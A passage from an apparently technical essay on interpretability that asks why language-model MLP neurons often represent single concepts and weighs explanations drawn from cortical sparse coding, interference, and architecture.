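The other choice is what to count as a single concept. Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which an auditor could count as one concept or two. A reader's comment on the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a harder case, a unit whose activity rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. An observer who had never heard of entropy would call the unit polysemantic, although entropy increases in both cases.

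Someone interpreting a neuron can always look for a broader concept that covers everything it does, so the label needs an independent check. Tigges and colleagues check it against the neuron's connections, and Shone and Dunlap check it against the neuron's output. Both methods are better grounded than a reader's impression of a list of passages, but neither compares the neuron with a known source, as Olshausen and Field could with their artificial images.

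### Single-purpose neurons without the neural conditions

If the 2026 estimates are roughly right, the prediction from cortex describes current models fairly well, but the estimates do not confirm the reasoning behind it. Neuron activations can be negative, training includes no explicit penalty on activity, and neurons in the same block do not inhibit one another. The number of neurons needed for each token also does not look like the result of a process that limits how many units are active.

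The InceptionV1 experiment supports the same conclusion. The unreadable last layer became readable, with the same data and network size, because the deep layers learned better. No theory of sparse coding includes better learning among its conditions. Architecture may matter in language models too. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let models represent more features without losing sparsity. A neuron that responds only when its input passes two tests for the same concept also has a narrower range of inputs to begin with.

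Another possibility is that sharing neurons would create too much interference. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where the noise would be too great and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors adds that a method for decomposing a model's weights found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If that holds generally, the blocks have enough units, which is one of the six conditions. The need for accurate computation would then explain single-purpose neurons, without a penalty on activity.

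Non-negativity could still be part of the explanation if most neurons use only one pole. Zhou and Klindt's simulations give some reason to doubt that it is essential, since their units stayed aligned with the sources even when a linear output let them go negative. This can be tested directly in real models. If non-negative activity helps to separate concepts, a neuron that is strongly active at only one pole should represent a single concept more often than either pole of a neuron that uses both. If there is no difference, the resemblance to cortex in this respect is probably a coincidence.
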